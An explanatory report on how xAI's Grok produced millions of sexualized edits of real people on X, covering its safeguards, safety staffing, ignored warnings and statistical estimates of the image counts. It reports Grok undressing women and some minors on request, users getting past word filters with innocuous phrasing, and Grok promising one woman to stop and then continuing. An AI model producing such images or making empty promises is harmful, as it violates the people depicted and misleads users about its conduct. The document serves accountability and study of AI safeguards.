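Some workers were also uneasy about the audio work. They compared it to "eavesdropping" and said that users "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end". A warning could prepare tutors for obscene recordings, but it did not inform the users who had recorded themselves in a car or a bedroom, thinking that only a machine could hear them.

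These accounts establish that the work hurt some people, but not how common serious harm was, how long it lasted or whether xAI's tutors fared worse than moderators elsewhere. Answering those questions would take a survey of the whole team, preferably one that compared tutors on sexual projects with colleagues working on finance or chemistry.

Workers also objected to what they were helping to build, which no exposure warning could have addressed. MediaPost reports that employees felt "compelled" to give their biometric data for Ani and the other avatars, so some may have contributed their own likeness to a sexual character. Lee reports that engineers were disturbed when Grok made pornography from photographs of real people, and that some left after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety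 concerns* said that many people at the company had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content.

The tutors had little job security during this period. On September 12, 2025, xAI emailed staff that it was cutting its team of generalist tutors, and at least 500 people lost their jobs. The company said it was hiring in other areas. Tangermann writes that a student who had finished high school in 2023 was by then in charge of training Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that in June 2026 xAI replaced Diego Pasini, its college-aged head of human data, with Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business. The team still had hundreds of members, working on subjects from finance to science.

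## The image tools and the safeguards around them

The worker on xAI's image generator began seeing requests to undress people in the spring of 2025. Grok had been making pictures for more than half a year by then, but its public account on X had only just started to edit photographs. These early releases matter because they gave xAI months to learn what people did with such tools before it made editing even easier with a button on X that December. Accounts of the affair usually begin with that button.

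### Release history

Image generation came with Grok-2, which xAI announced on August 13, 2024, according to the copy of the announcement on the technology site Notebookcheck, though some later accounts give August 14. Grok-2 generated images with Flux, a model from the German startup Black Forest Labs, and was available only to paying X subscribers. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!", a boast that Fortune (2024) attributed to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails. Grok did have some limits, including a reported ban on nudity mentioned in GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*, though xAI had not published a detailed content policy.

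That December xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. The Decoder (2024) covered the model on December 7, two days before xAI officially announced it. In the announcement, *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), the company advertised realistic portraits of people and promised that X users would "soon" be able to edit pictures they uploaded. Its example of an edit was a cat redrawn in anime style. xAI did not mention any safeguards in the announcement.

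The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who received written answers from X Corp. and xAI, provides the best dates for 2025. In March, xAI let people ask the public Grok account for a picture, and about a month later it let them ask the account to edit one. From about April, a stranger could have Grok alter a woman's photo in her own thread, about eight months before the wave. This matches when the image worker remembers the requests beginning.

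In July 2025, Grok Imagine replaced Aurora in the app, on the website, in X's own tools and in the public account. The new model was better at preserving the face in an uploaded photo, which helps someone trying out a haircut but also makes a fake picture of a real person more convincing.

Imagine also had a "spicy" mode for more sexual pictures and videos. In a lawsuit quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, called the mode "built to produce nudity". SpaceX used milder words in its share-sale filing, describing modes such as Spicy and Unhinged as "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs" (*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). SpaceX's wording would fit a chatbot that swears, while Jones's is closer to what Musk later said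 Grok should allow, which included some nudity. But a setting that permits nudity does not explain the many pictures from the winter wave that showed real women in bikinis.

xAI added the "Edit image" button to pictures on X on December 23 and 24, 2025, including pictures that other people had posted. Musk advertised it on Christmas Day with a video in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes the anger of artists, some of whom threatened to leave because X did not notify people when someone edited their images. The image tools on X were free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

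Virginia's lawsuit dates the release of image generation and editing to all users to December 2025. The button did appear then, but Grok's public account had been editing photos since about April. Clicking the button took users to Grok.com, where the result stayed private unless they shared or posted it. The Canadian commissioner found that the trouble arose mainly through the public account, so the button may have contributed mostly by showing everyone on X that Grok could alter a stranger's photo.

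X added another image editor in April 2026, this time in the box where users write their own posts. Users can describe an edit for Grok to make, or blur part of a picture before posting it. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts this with X's earlier "far more freewheeling approach" to Grok edits.

### Training data and refusals

A developer can start preventing sexualized images before training by removing sexual pictures from the data. A model trained without nudity will draw naked bodies badly. But it can still draw people in bikinis, since few developers would think of removing beach photos and swimwear catalogs, which are common on the internet. Removing only illegal material is also not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce sexual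 images of children even if its training data contained none.

xAI has disclosed little about its data beyond saying that it trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet". The plaintiffs in a class action covered in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not use standard methods to filter out sexual and abusive content. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS that xAI had sued to block a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. She thought it possible that Grok's training data contained no child abuse imagery.

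Developers can also use labels like those from xAI's tutors to train a model to refuse requests. The model can then refuse some requests that nobody anticipated, but nobody knows exactly which ones it will refuse, and it may decline a request once and grant it the next time. Ashley St. Clair told CBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent, promised to stop making images of her, and then made more. A chatbot can write such a promise without any change to the software. To keep the promise, xAI would have needed to record her objection and check later requests against it.

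### Checks on the request and the photo

A developer can also put separate filters around the model. Many are classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that before the wave it had already filtered both requests and results, in part with classifiers that checked for words such as "child". A word filter is quick, takes little computing power, and stops people who openly ask for something forbidden. But it misses abusive requests phrased in innocuous-sounding terms, and X Corp. and xAI told the commissioner that users had got past their safeguards this way. If engineers make the filter stricter, it starts to block harmless requests, such as a teacher asking for a drawing of a child on a swing.

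Tuning the word list cannot fully solve this, because a request to edit a photo includes the photo as well as the words. Asking for different clothes is harmless if the photo shows a shop mannequin but may be abusive if it shows a stranger. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of public Grok conversations on X, found that users often sexualized a person through small changes to clothing, pose or setting, many of which looked innocent on their own. A filter therefore has to check the whole conversation, the source photo and the result together.

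Checking the photo supplies some of the missing information. Software can estimate whether it shows a real person, whether that person looks like a child, and whether the face belongs to someone famous. These estimates can be wrong, and age estimates are least reliable for teenagers, for whom accuracy matters a great deal. Software also cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed to the edit. A beach photo looks the same whether it shows the user, a friend who consented, or a woman who doesn't know about the edit.

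X Corp. and xAI told the commissioner that they had no process for obtaining the consent of people in the pictures, and argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. But a company can refuse every sexualizing edit of a real person's photograph without needing to check for consent. xAI later reported that it had improved its detection of images of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

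### Checks on the finished image

An output filter examines the generated image, so it can catch nudity however the user worded the request. But a nudity detector will allow a bikini, and a detector that blocks all bikinis will also block swimwear advertisements. To recognize the abuse, the filter has to compare the result with the source image and detect, for example, that a woman who was wearing a coat is now wearing very little. xAI had output filters before the wave of sexualized images, but it has not published what they looked for or how often they failed. It also gave the commissioner no figures showing that its later measures worked in the app and on the website.

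Companies combine filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three filters each miss one abusive request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one abusive request in 1,000 gets past all three. But the mistakes are often related. An ordinary-sounding request for a revealing outfit contains no forbidden word and produces no nudity, so a word filter and a nudity detector both let it through. If all three filters miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, the same as with a single filter.

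Developers look for such gaps by red-teaming, or attacking their own product as a malicious user would. Pfefferkorn pointed out that US law has no exception for testing when the imagery is illegal, so a developer who checks whether a model can make child abuse material risks prosecution. She has called for a safe harbor that would legally protect people who do such tests in good faith. The legal risk helps explain why a company might not know how its model handles requests involving children. It does much less to explain the edits of adults, since xAI could have tested for those with photographs of consenting staff in swimwear.

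### Matching against known images

X usually searched for CSAM by comparing files with a database of known illegal images, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it used the database of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and similar lists. Software reduces each file to a fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes on the list, so the company can recognize an illegal image without keeping a copy.

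A simple version of the method shrinks a picture to a grid of eight squares by eight and turns it gray. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others, which gives a string of 64 digits. Saving the picture at a lower quality might change two or three digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. Suppose the company treats any difference of ten digits or fewer as a match. If the digits were as random as coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. Real pictures have more in common than random digits would, so a working system needs a subtler fingerprint.

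Fingerprint matching is a good way to find copies, but somebody must first identify the image and add it to the list. If a user asks an image generator to sexualize an ordinary school photo, neither picture will be on the list, because the original is innocent and the edited version is new. Once investigators have found the edited version and added its fingerprint, the software can stop people from sharing it, but a different edit of the same photo may need another entry.

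Matching can still prevent people from uploading known abuse images for editing, but it cannot be the main defense for a product that makes a new picture for every request. One of the Post's sources said that X's moderation filters were ill-equipped for the new AI-generated nudity.

### Action against accounts

xAI's rules forbid sexualizing children and "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". The company told the commissioner that it removes such content when it detects it, acts against the user and, where appropriate, reports them to the police. Rankin reports that it repeated this to reporters in November 2026, saying its measures included "actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement".

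Suspending accounts can stop persistent offenders, and the threat of prosecution may deter others. But both penalties come after the picture has been made and, in a public thread, usually after other people have seen it. They also work best when there are few offenders.

xAI seems to have expected few. In a privacy assessment of Grok, it relied partly on limiting how much people could do without logging in, so that it could trace abuse to an account and ban the user. The commissioner found that xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might make them. When undressing strangers becomes a popular joke, thousands of users with clean records may each make one picture, and a ban does nothing for the person in it.

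### Request, production and publication in one step

Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok's place on X removed obstacles that used to slow this kind of abuse. Someone who wanted a sexual fake of a real person once had to find a capable tool, often a specialist "nudifier" site, then obtain and upload a photo of the target. The tool made the picture in private, and the user had to publish it elsewhere. Each step took effort, and the delay before publication gave the user time to reconsider.

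Users needed only one short reply to the public Grok account to request an altered image, since the tool and usually the photo were already on X. David Thiel, the former technology chief of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that merging the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale.

xAI had seen the matter differently. It told the Canadian commissioner that the public account needed no separate privacy assessment because it gave users "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, one that made pictures and one that posted them. This may be a fair description of the data processing, but it overlooks how people behave. Many who would never search for a nudifier site, upload a colleague's photo and then publish the result might still type a reply when everyone else in the thread is doing it.

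The commissioner's finding that the trouble arose mainly through the public account supports Fontana and colleagues, since the app and the website used the same image model. The comparison is limited, however, because outsiders could not see the pictures users kept in the app. xAI also told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful ones there.

Their argument also applies less well to the "Edit image" button, which left users to post the result themselves. Grok did not create the demand for such pictures. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier research on 20 popular nudification websites, many of which targeted women. Grok's public account offered similar edits to a much wider group and gave the results an audience.

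The company controls both the image model and the account that posts the picture, so it can hold each picture back until a filter has examined it. Fontana and colleagues recommend this kind of check to detect edits that sexualize a real person. The checks would use some computing time and block some legitimate requests, including those from people who want a revealing picture of themselves. That group seems small, since users presented themselves as the person pictured in fewer than 4% of the conversations that the researchers confirmed as sexualizing.

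### Musk's rule on law and nudity

In January 2026 Musk said that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the laws of any given country or state. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 14 post in which he added that Grok, with its adult setting switched on, was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films, with variations for local law.

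Musk's nudity standard is fairly clear when a user describes an invented person in words, although someone still has to decide whether the result looks adult. It is harder to apply to edited photographs. The person in an uploaded photo is normally real, so the standard forbids showing her topless, but it does not mention bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. It also divides people into real and imaginary, while an edit may combine a real woman's face with a body the model invented. The standard protects her only if her face is enough to make the picture count as real. Some uploads are AI-generated pictures of people who do not exist, and a filter may not be able to distinguish them from photos of real people.

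Local law is difficult to apply as well. Suppose a man in Texas asks Grok to alter a photo of a woman in London, and Grok posts the result in a thread with readers in Toronto. The company can estimate where the man is, but it may not know where the woman lives. It has to decide whether to apply the law where he is, where she lives or where the readers are.

Even when it is clear which country's law applies, the image alone may not show whether it is legal. That may depend on whether the woman consented, what the man intended or whether he shared the image. A filter therefore cannot apply the rule "obey the law" by itself. Lawyers and engineers have to turn the rule into specific categories, and it does not protect the woman from edits that they leave out or that the law does not yet cover.

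xAI's written ban on pornographic depictions of people goes further than Musk's principle, because it applies whether or not local law forbids the picture. But it would take a broad reading of "pornographic" to cover an ordinary bikini. The Canadian commissioner also observed that the terms did not seem to prohibit sexualized deepfakes made with the person's consent, which again makes the rule depend on something that xAI did not check.

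### Limits at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google used to avoid many of these judgments by restricting all pictures of well-known people. In August 2024, OpenAI's rules for its generator Dall-E barred users from making images of politicians, according to GZERO Media. That December, The Decoder published a comparison, credited to xAI, in which Google's Imagen and OpenAI's Dall-E refused to draw Musk. Such a ban blocks harmless satire along with sexual fakes, but it spares the company from deciding how much clothing is enough. It protects famous people best, because a company can list politicians and film stars but has no such list of private individuals, and many of the people in the Grok pictures were unknown to the public.

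These limits were already loosening when the Post published its investigation. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that the biggest AI companies had typically set strict limits on making and editing images, to prevent child abuse material and fakes of celebrities. They paraphrased David Evan Harris, the former Meta researcher, as saying that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but that "now those guardrails are coming down". The refusals of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI and Google allow in 2026.

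## The safety staff and the warnings they gave

xAI had few people to build filters and refusals, notice when they failed and persuade managers to pay for something better. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, according to two sources who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon, not to moderate content. Nothing in the Post's account suggests that it reviewed pictures of women in bikinis. Doubling its size might only have added people working on threats like cyberweapons.

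The Post contrasts this with the "dozens" of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals, but gives no count for any one company. Gold's January 2026 CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, also calls xAI's team small compared with its competitors', without giving numbers. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but the reported gap is wide enough that xAI's team would still be smaller even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

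xAI also had far fewer users to protect. If OpenAI had 30 such staff in September 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, that was one for every 23 million. Three people at xAI, with 64 million monthly users, come to one for every 21 million. But a team that tests whether a model can help write malicious code has much the same work to do whether a million people use it or a billion. For that kind of work, the raw headcount is the better comparison.

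A few senior leaders at xAI, who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior, were responsible for preventing other widespread harms. X had its own trust and safety staff, which was also shrinking. The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* cited two people with direct knowledge who said that X had laid off half the engineers who built its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. The team had more than 100 members before Musk bought the company and fewer than 20 just before the layoffs in October 2025. Fewer than ten remained when xAI's editing tools arrived two months later. These figures don't include the moderators who review posts.

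### Warnings inside the companies

Two people told the Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. The article does not name the managers they warned. One of Gold's sources said that staff had also raised concerns with Musk himself, but about inappropriate Grok content in general. The evidence that Musk was told about the risk of illegal images is therefore weaker than the evidence that management was.

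Gold notes that The Information reported in November 2025, a month before the wave of sexualized images, that staff at X feared Grok's image tool "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images." That report provides a check on the accounts of former employees, who may remember their warnings as clearer than they were when they speak after a scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues do not quote any of the internal messages. If those messages survive, they matter to the lawsuits over the images because they could show who knew what and when.

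Two people also told the Post that X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. The article doesn't explain why, but xAI's structure is a likely reason. Its small AI safety team dealt with other dangers, and a handful of leaders shared the remaining duties. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes a former employee who said that many release decisions took place in a company-wide group chat on X that included Musk. Gold's sources added that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted in public.

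Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety to its leadership. According to The American Bazaar, Kim mainly blames xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, not Musk. Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety, so Kim is accusing the executive in charge of safety of obstructing it.

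No court has yet tested these claims. Kim argues in his complaint that some of the risks he identified later appeared publicly in Grok's controversial outputs. That description could fit the chatbot's antisemitic replies as well as its undressing of people in images, so his case is weaker evidence of a warning about images than the accounts from X.

Musk was meanwhile pushing for fewer limits, according to one of Gold's sources. The source said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok, and that at a meeting in the weeks before the wave he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, which the source did not specify. xAI answered CNN's questions only with its automatic press email, "Legacy Media Lies."

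### Public warnings from May 2025

The problem was reported in the news as well as inside xAI. On May 6, 2025, the technology site 404 Media published *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), which described how users were replying to women's photos with the request "remove her clothes." Grok then replied in the same thread with a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a chat containing one. It refused requests for full nudity. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted the practice. Maiberg argued that it was especially harmful, even without nudity, because it was easy and public.

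The practice was small at that point. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Newcombe described dozens of users and a trend that seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok for an explanation, its reply mentioned "a gap in our safeguards" and a review of its policies. Neither that reply nor Grok's later promise to St. Clair is evidence of what xAI's staff knew or did.

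A change in Grok's behavior is better evidence. After Maiberg's report, Grok began answering these requests with "I can't help with that," according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The timing suggests that someone at xAI had seen the coverage and tightened the safeguards. If so, the company knew of the problem by May and could do something about it.

Whatever xAI changed did not stop people from using Grok to make sexualized images. *How X users are exploiting Grok AI's prompt to undress women*, by the Nigerian fact-checking organization Dubawa, documented more cases, including an altered picture that had 121,700 views by May 24. Some of those edits may have predated the new refusals. But the complaint about Grok's edits that drew more than 27 million views came in June, and Common Sense Media found that people had been using the Grok account for sexually explicit deepfakes,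 mainly of women and girls, since that summer. Although one person can account for several views, a post viewed that many times would have been hard for X's managers to miss.

In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn also warned that a company without a "hard line" on sexual content would face "more gray areas," such as the ages xAI's tutors had to guess.

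The press had described the images that followed more exactly than X's safety teams had, at least as the Post reports their warnings. The staff worried about children and celebrities, while Maiberg's article was about ordinary women whose pictures strangers altered in public. Neither warning shows whether managers could have foreseen millions of images. xAI rated the risk as low in its privacy assessment, and with dozens of known offenders in May, managers might honestly have thought the problem minor, but that was harder to claim after June.

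### What xAI had promised

xAI had published two kinds of safety commitment by then: frameworks for managing severe risks, and rules for users. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), released in February, the company said it intended to build "adequate safeguards" into Grok before general release. The filters it described there were for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

The full *Risk Management Framework* of August 20 (xAI, 2025) again concentrated on catastrophe, particularly requests that might lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Under the framework, xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but there was no such limit for undressing people in images.

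Some of the promises sound broader, and the events of 2025 fit them badly:

- xAI said it would designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing the risks it had identified. Safety staff at X could not tell whom to contact.
- It said it monitored Grok's public conversations on X and responded rapidly to risks. Users complained for months about edits made in those conversations.
- It said employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, with protection from retaliation. Kim alleges that xAI fired him the next month for raising safety concerns.

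xAI could reply that it broke none of these promises, since each referred to the risks in the framework and sexual imagery was not among them. The reply works less well for images of children. xAI called it "our most basic safeguard" to have its models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. An open request for child sexual abuse material fits that description.

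In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch argued that the framework would do very little to reduce even the risks it was meant to address. For example, ailabwatch criticized a rule that allowed xAI to release a model if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, which it considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic danger.

xAI dated its next version December 31, 2025, the day Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. There xAI (2025) kept the same three categories of model behavior: openness to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities that could serve harmful ends. In the version of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) listed four main areas of risk, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Sexual imagery was still not one of them, though the company said it might assess other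 risks too. It took the four areas from a European Union code of practice for AI developers, so their narrowness is not peculiar to xAI. A framework of this type is simply the wrong place to look for protection against a fake bikini picture.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* that took effect on January 2, 2025 already prohibited users from sexualizing children, depicting people pornographically, or violating anyone's privacy (xAI, 2025). On this subject, the company itself undertook only to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC and to act against accounts if it chose.

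Exactly a year later, Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, "in apparent violation" of this policy. Although it was technically the users who broke the rules, xAI controlled Grok, and a ban on users means little when the company's own product will make the banned content for them.

The company has since made its rule for users more specific. The policy in force since August 14, 2026 prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXSI, 2026). This covers many of the bikini edits that the old ban on pornographic depictions arguably missed.

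### The departures

Three senior employees announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving xAI. Gold identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led the training of Grok's personality and behavior. Post-training is the later stage of training, which uses labels like those from xAI's tutors.

Gold places the announcements around the time of Musk's meeting about the limits on Imagine, but neither CNN nor the Post gives a reason for any of the departures. None of the three is known to have linked their departure to sexualized images. They announced they were leaving weeks before the wave of such images, so they cannot have been reacting to it, though earlier disputes might have played a part. The departures meant that xAI was losing its head of product safety just before it added an "Edit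 image" button to other people's photographs.

More people left in 2026. Jimmy Ba announced his departure on February 10, thanking Musk and saying he would stay close "as a friend of the team." The Decoder reported that Musk said some of the recent exits were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution." Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who had overseen image generation, left in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

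Two former employees gave Field a much harsher account. One, who left in early 2026, called safety "a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let the safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for things like child abuse material. He said this partly explained Grok's turn to sexual content. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk equated safety with censorship.

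The first man's explanation does not fit the dates well. xAI had released Ani and begun labelling sexual material by the summer of 2025, months before the three senior employees announced they were leaving. Losing safety staff may have made matters worse, but it did not start the change. Field also notes that the new organization chart Musk shared has no safety team, though the chart divides xAI into four product areas and a small team could have existed inside one of them.

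### Hiring after the scandal

By the time the Post published its investigation, xAI was advertising several new AI safety jobs and one for a manager to handle responses to law enforcement. One of the safety recruits would build machine-learning models to catch prohibited content in areas including child safety. This work was much more relevant to what had gone wrong on X than the old team's work on cyberweapons.

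Job advertisements are evidence of what a company wants, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not report how many of the advertised jobs xAI filled. In its June 2026 framework, xAI again promises to designate risk owners and says it will watch public comments on X for signs of trouble, but it does not give the size of its safety team. No public headcount for late 2026 is available to compare with the two or three people of the year before.

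## How many sexualized images Grok made

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made. The Commissioner reported that X Corp. answered with the number of posts it had removed after reports from users in Canada, which was 126 by March 6, 2026. That figure depends on people noticing and reporting pictures and on X agreeing to act, so it doesn't indicate how many pictures Grok produced. Estimates of the total come from outsiders who collected the pictures that the public Grok account posted on X.

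Four such estimates appeared in January 2026. CCDH and the New York Times (Conger and colleagues) both published theirs on January 22. Bouchaud had already analyzed an earlier set of images for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, counted a single day's output for Bloomberg, whose article The Star reprinted in full as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

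| Who counted | Dates | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women and children | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%, with no estimated total |
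| Oh | 24 hours over January 5 and 6 | Not published | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

### The CCDH calculation

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.62 million or so that Grok posted in 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, and 101 of those seemed to show children, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. To estimate the totals, CCDH assumed that the other images contained the same proportions:

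- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million sexualized images
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 23,300 sexualized images of children

Each picture in the sample therefore represents 231 pictures on X. Over eleven days, 23,300 images come to one every 41 seconds, a figure that many news reports repeated. Grok's output rose steeply during that period, so the actual rate must have been lower than this average on the first days and higher at the peak.

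An error in the 4.62 million figure would change both results by the same proportion, so the figure matters as much as the sample. It can be checked against the count by Conger and colleagues, who used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and found just over 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31. CCDH's period began two days earlier, which leaves about 200,000 images for December 29 and 30. That is plausible because the Times counted 311,762 in the nine days that ended on December 30, and requests were already climbing.

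CCDH is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court had dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the estimate came out. But the Times found nearly the same number of images per day, so CCDH is unlikely to have inflated the total.

### Chance, and mistakes in judging the pictures

A different random sample would have given slightly different results. The count of a rare kind of image usually varies by about its square root, which is roughly ten for the 101 images of children in the sample. Statisticians commonly allow twice that in each direction, which gives a range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The estimate for all sexualized images is much more precise, at three million, give or take about 30,000.

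Mistakes in classifying the images could also shift the results, and a larger sample would not reduce those mistakes. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualized, and how old the person looked. The model had an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong in the category) and recall (the share of images in the category that the model flags).

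If the F1 score of 95% applies to the sexualized category, it is compatible with quite different totals. With a precision of 91% and a recall of 99%, the model would flag too many images, and the true total would be about 2.8 million. With a precision of 99% and a recall of 91%, it would flag too few, and the true total would be about 3.3 million. The gap between these totals is about eight times as wide as the range due to chance.

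Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou had this problem in their later study of Grok on X. Their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have fulfilled a request for intimate imagery, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. So many false alarms are less likely in the January estimates, because false alarms make up a large share of flagged cases mainly when real cases are rare, and in early January they were very common. People also disagree about such pictures. When three of the researchers separately judged 200 conversations, they differed over whether a picture was intimate, whether it showed a real person and whether the edit had made it more explicit.

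### How many of the images showed children

CCDH staff checked by hand every image that the model had identified as showing a child, and kept those in which the person was clearly a minor. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson describing the sample as "manually reviewed", presumably referring to this step. The results table labels the analysis "AI-assisted".

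The check removes images of adults that the model misclassified as children, but it misses images of children misclassified as adults unless somebody also reviewed the other 12,894 sexualized images. If 1% of those showed a child, the sample would contain another 129 images of children, and the estimate would rise from 23,300 to about 53,000.

Age is easy to misjudge in these pictures. Bouchaud found that the women in Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, and that 92% looked younger than 30. Many therefore looked close to 18, where a small error changes whether someone is counted as a minor. An edit can also make a real girl of 16 look older by giving her an adult's body, and an invented person has no true age.

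AI Forensics found a smaller share. Using Google's Gemini model, it classified about 2% of its 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing people aged 18 or younger. That 2% includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in any kind of clothing, so it is not the share of sexualized children. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in Grok's images looked younger than five.

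Bouchaud's count of 30 in 20,000 is a rate of 0.15%, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%. Bouchaud's rate would give about 6,900 in 4.62 million images. Chance alone does not explain the difference, since even a generous allowance for it raises Bouchaud's count to no more than about 41. However, the two studies covered different dates, and CCDH also counted children in sexual poses whatever they were wearing. CCDH's total excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly anime, which it estimated separately.

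CCDH's figure of 23,000 is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence supports a range from several thousand to several tens of thousands of photorealistic images. On January 15, 29% of the child images in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some others were still reachable by direct link after X removed the posts.

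### Why one study found 65 percent and another 41

The gap exists mainly because Conger and colleagues at the Times counted only sexualized images of women, while CCDH counted those of everyone. The Times used one AI model to pick out images that contained women and a second to judge whether those images were sexual. Reporters then reviewed a selection by hand. CCDH would count an image of a man in a thong, but the Times would not. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini had encouraged people to make many such images.

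In the AI Forensics study, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized images, about 53% of all the images in its sample were sexualized pictures of women. That would account for about half of the gap, leaving 12 percentage points unexplained.

Different definitions of "sexualized" probably explain most of the rest. According to Engadget, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as pictures showing sexual positions or sexual fluids. The Times does not give its second model's exact criteria, but its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to detect sexual content. A tool of that kind may well not flag a picture of someone in an ordinary swimsuit. The Times reporters also called their estimate of "at least" 41% conservative.

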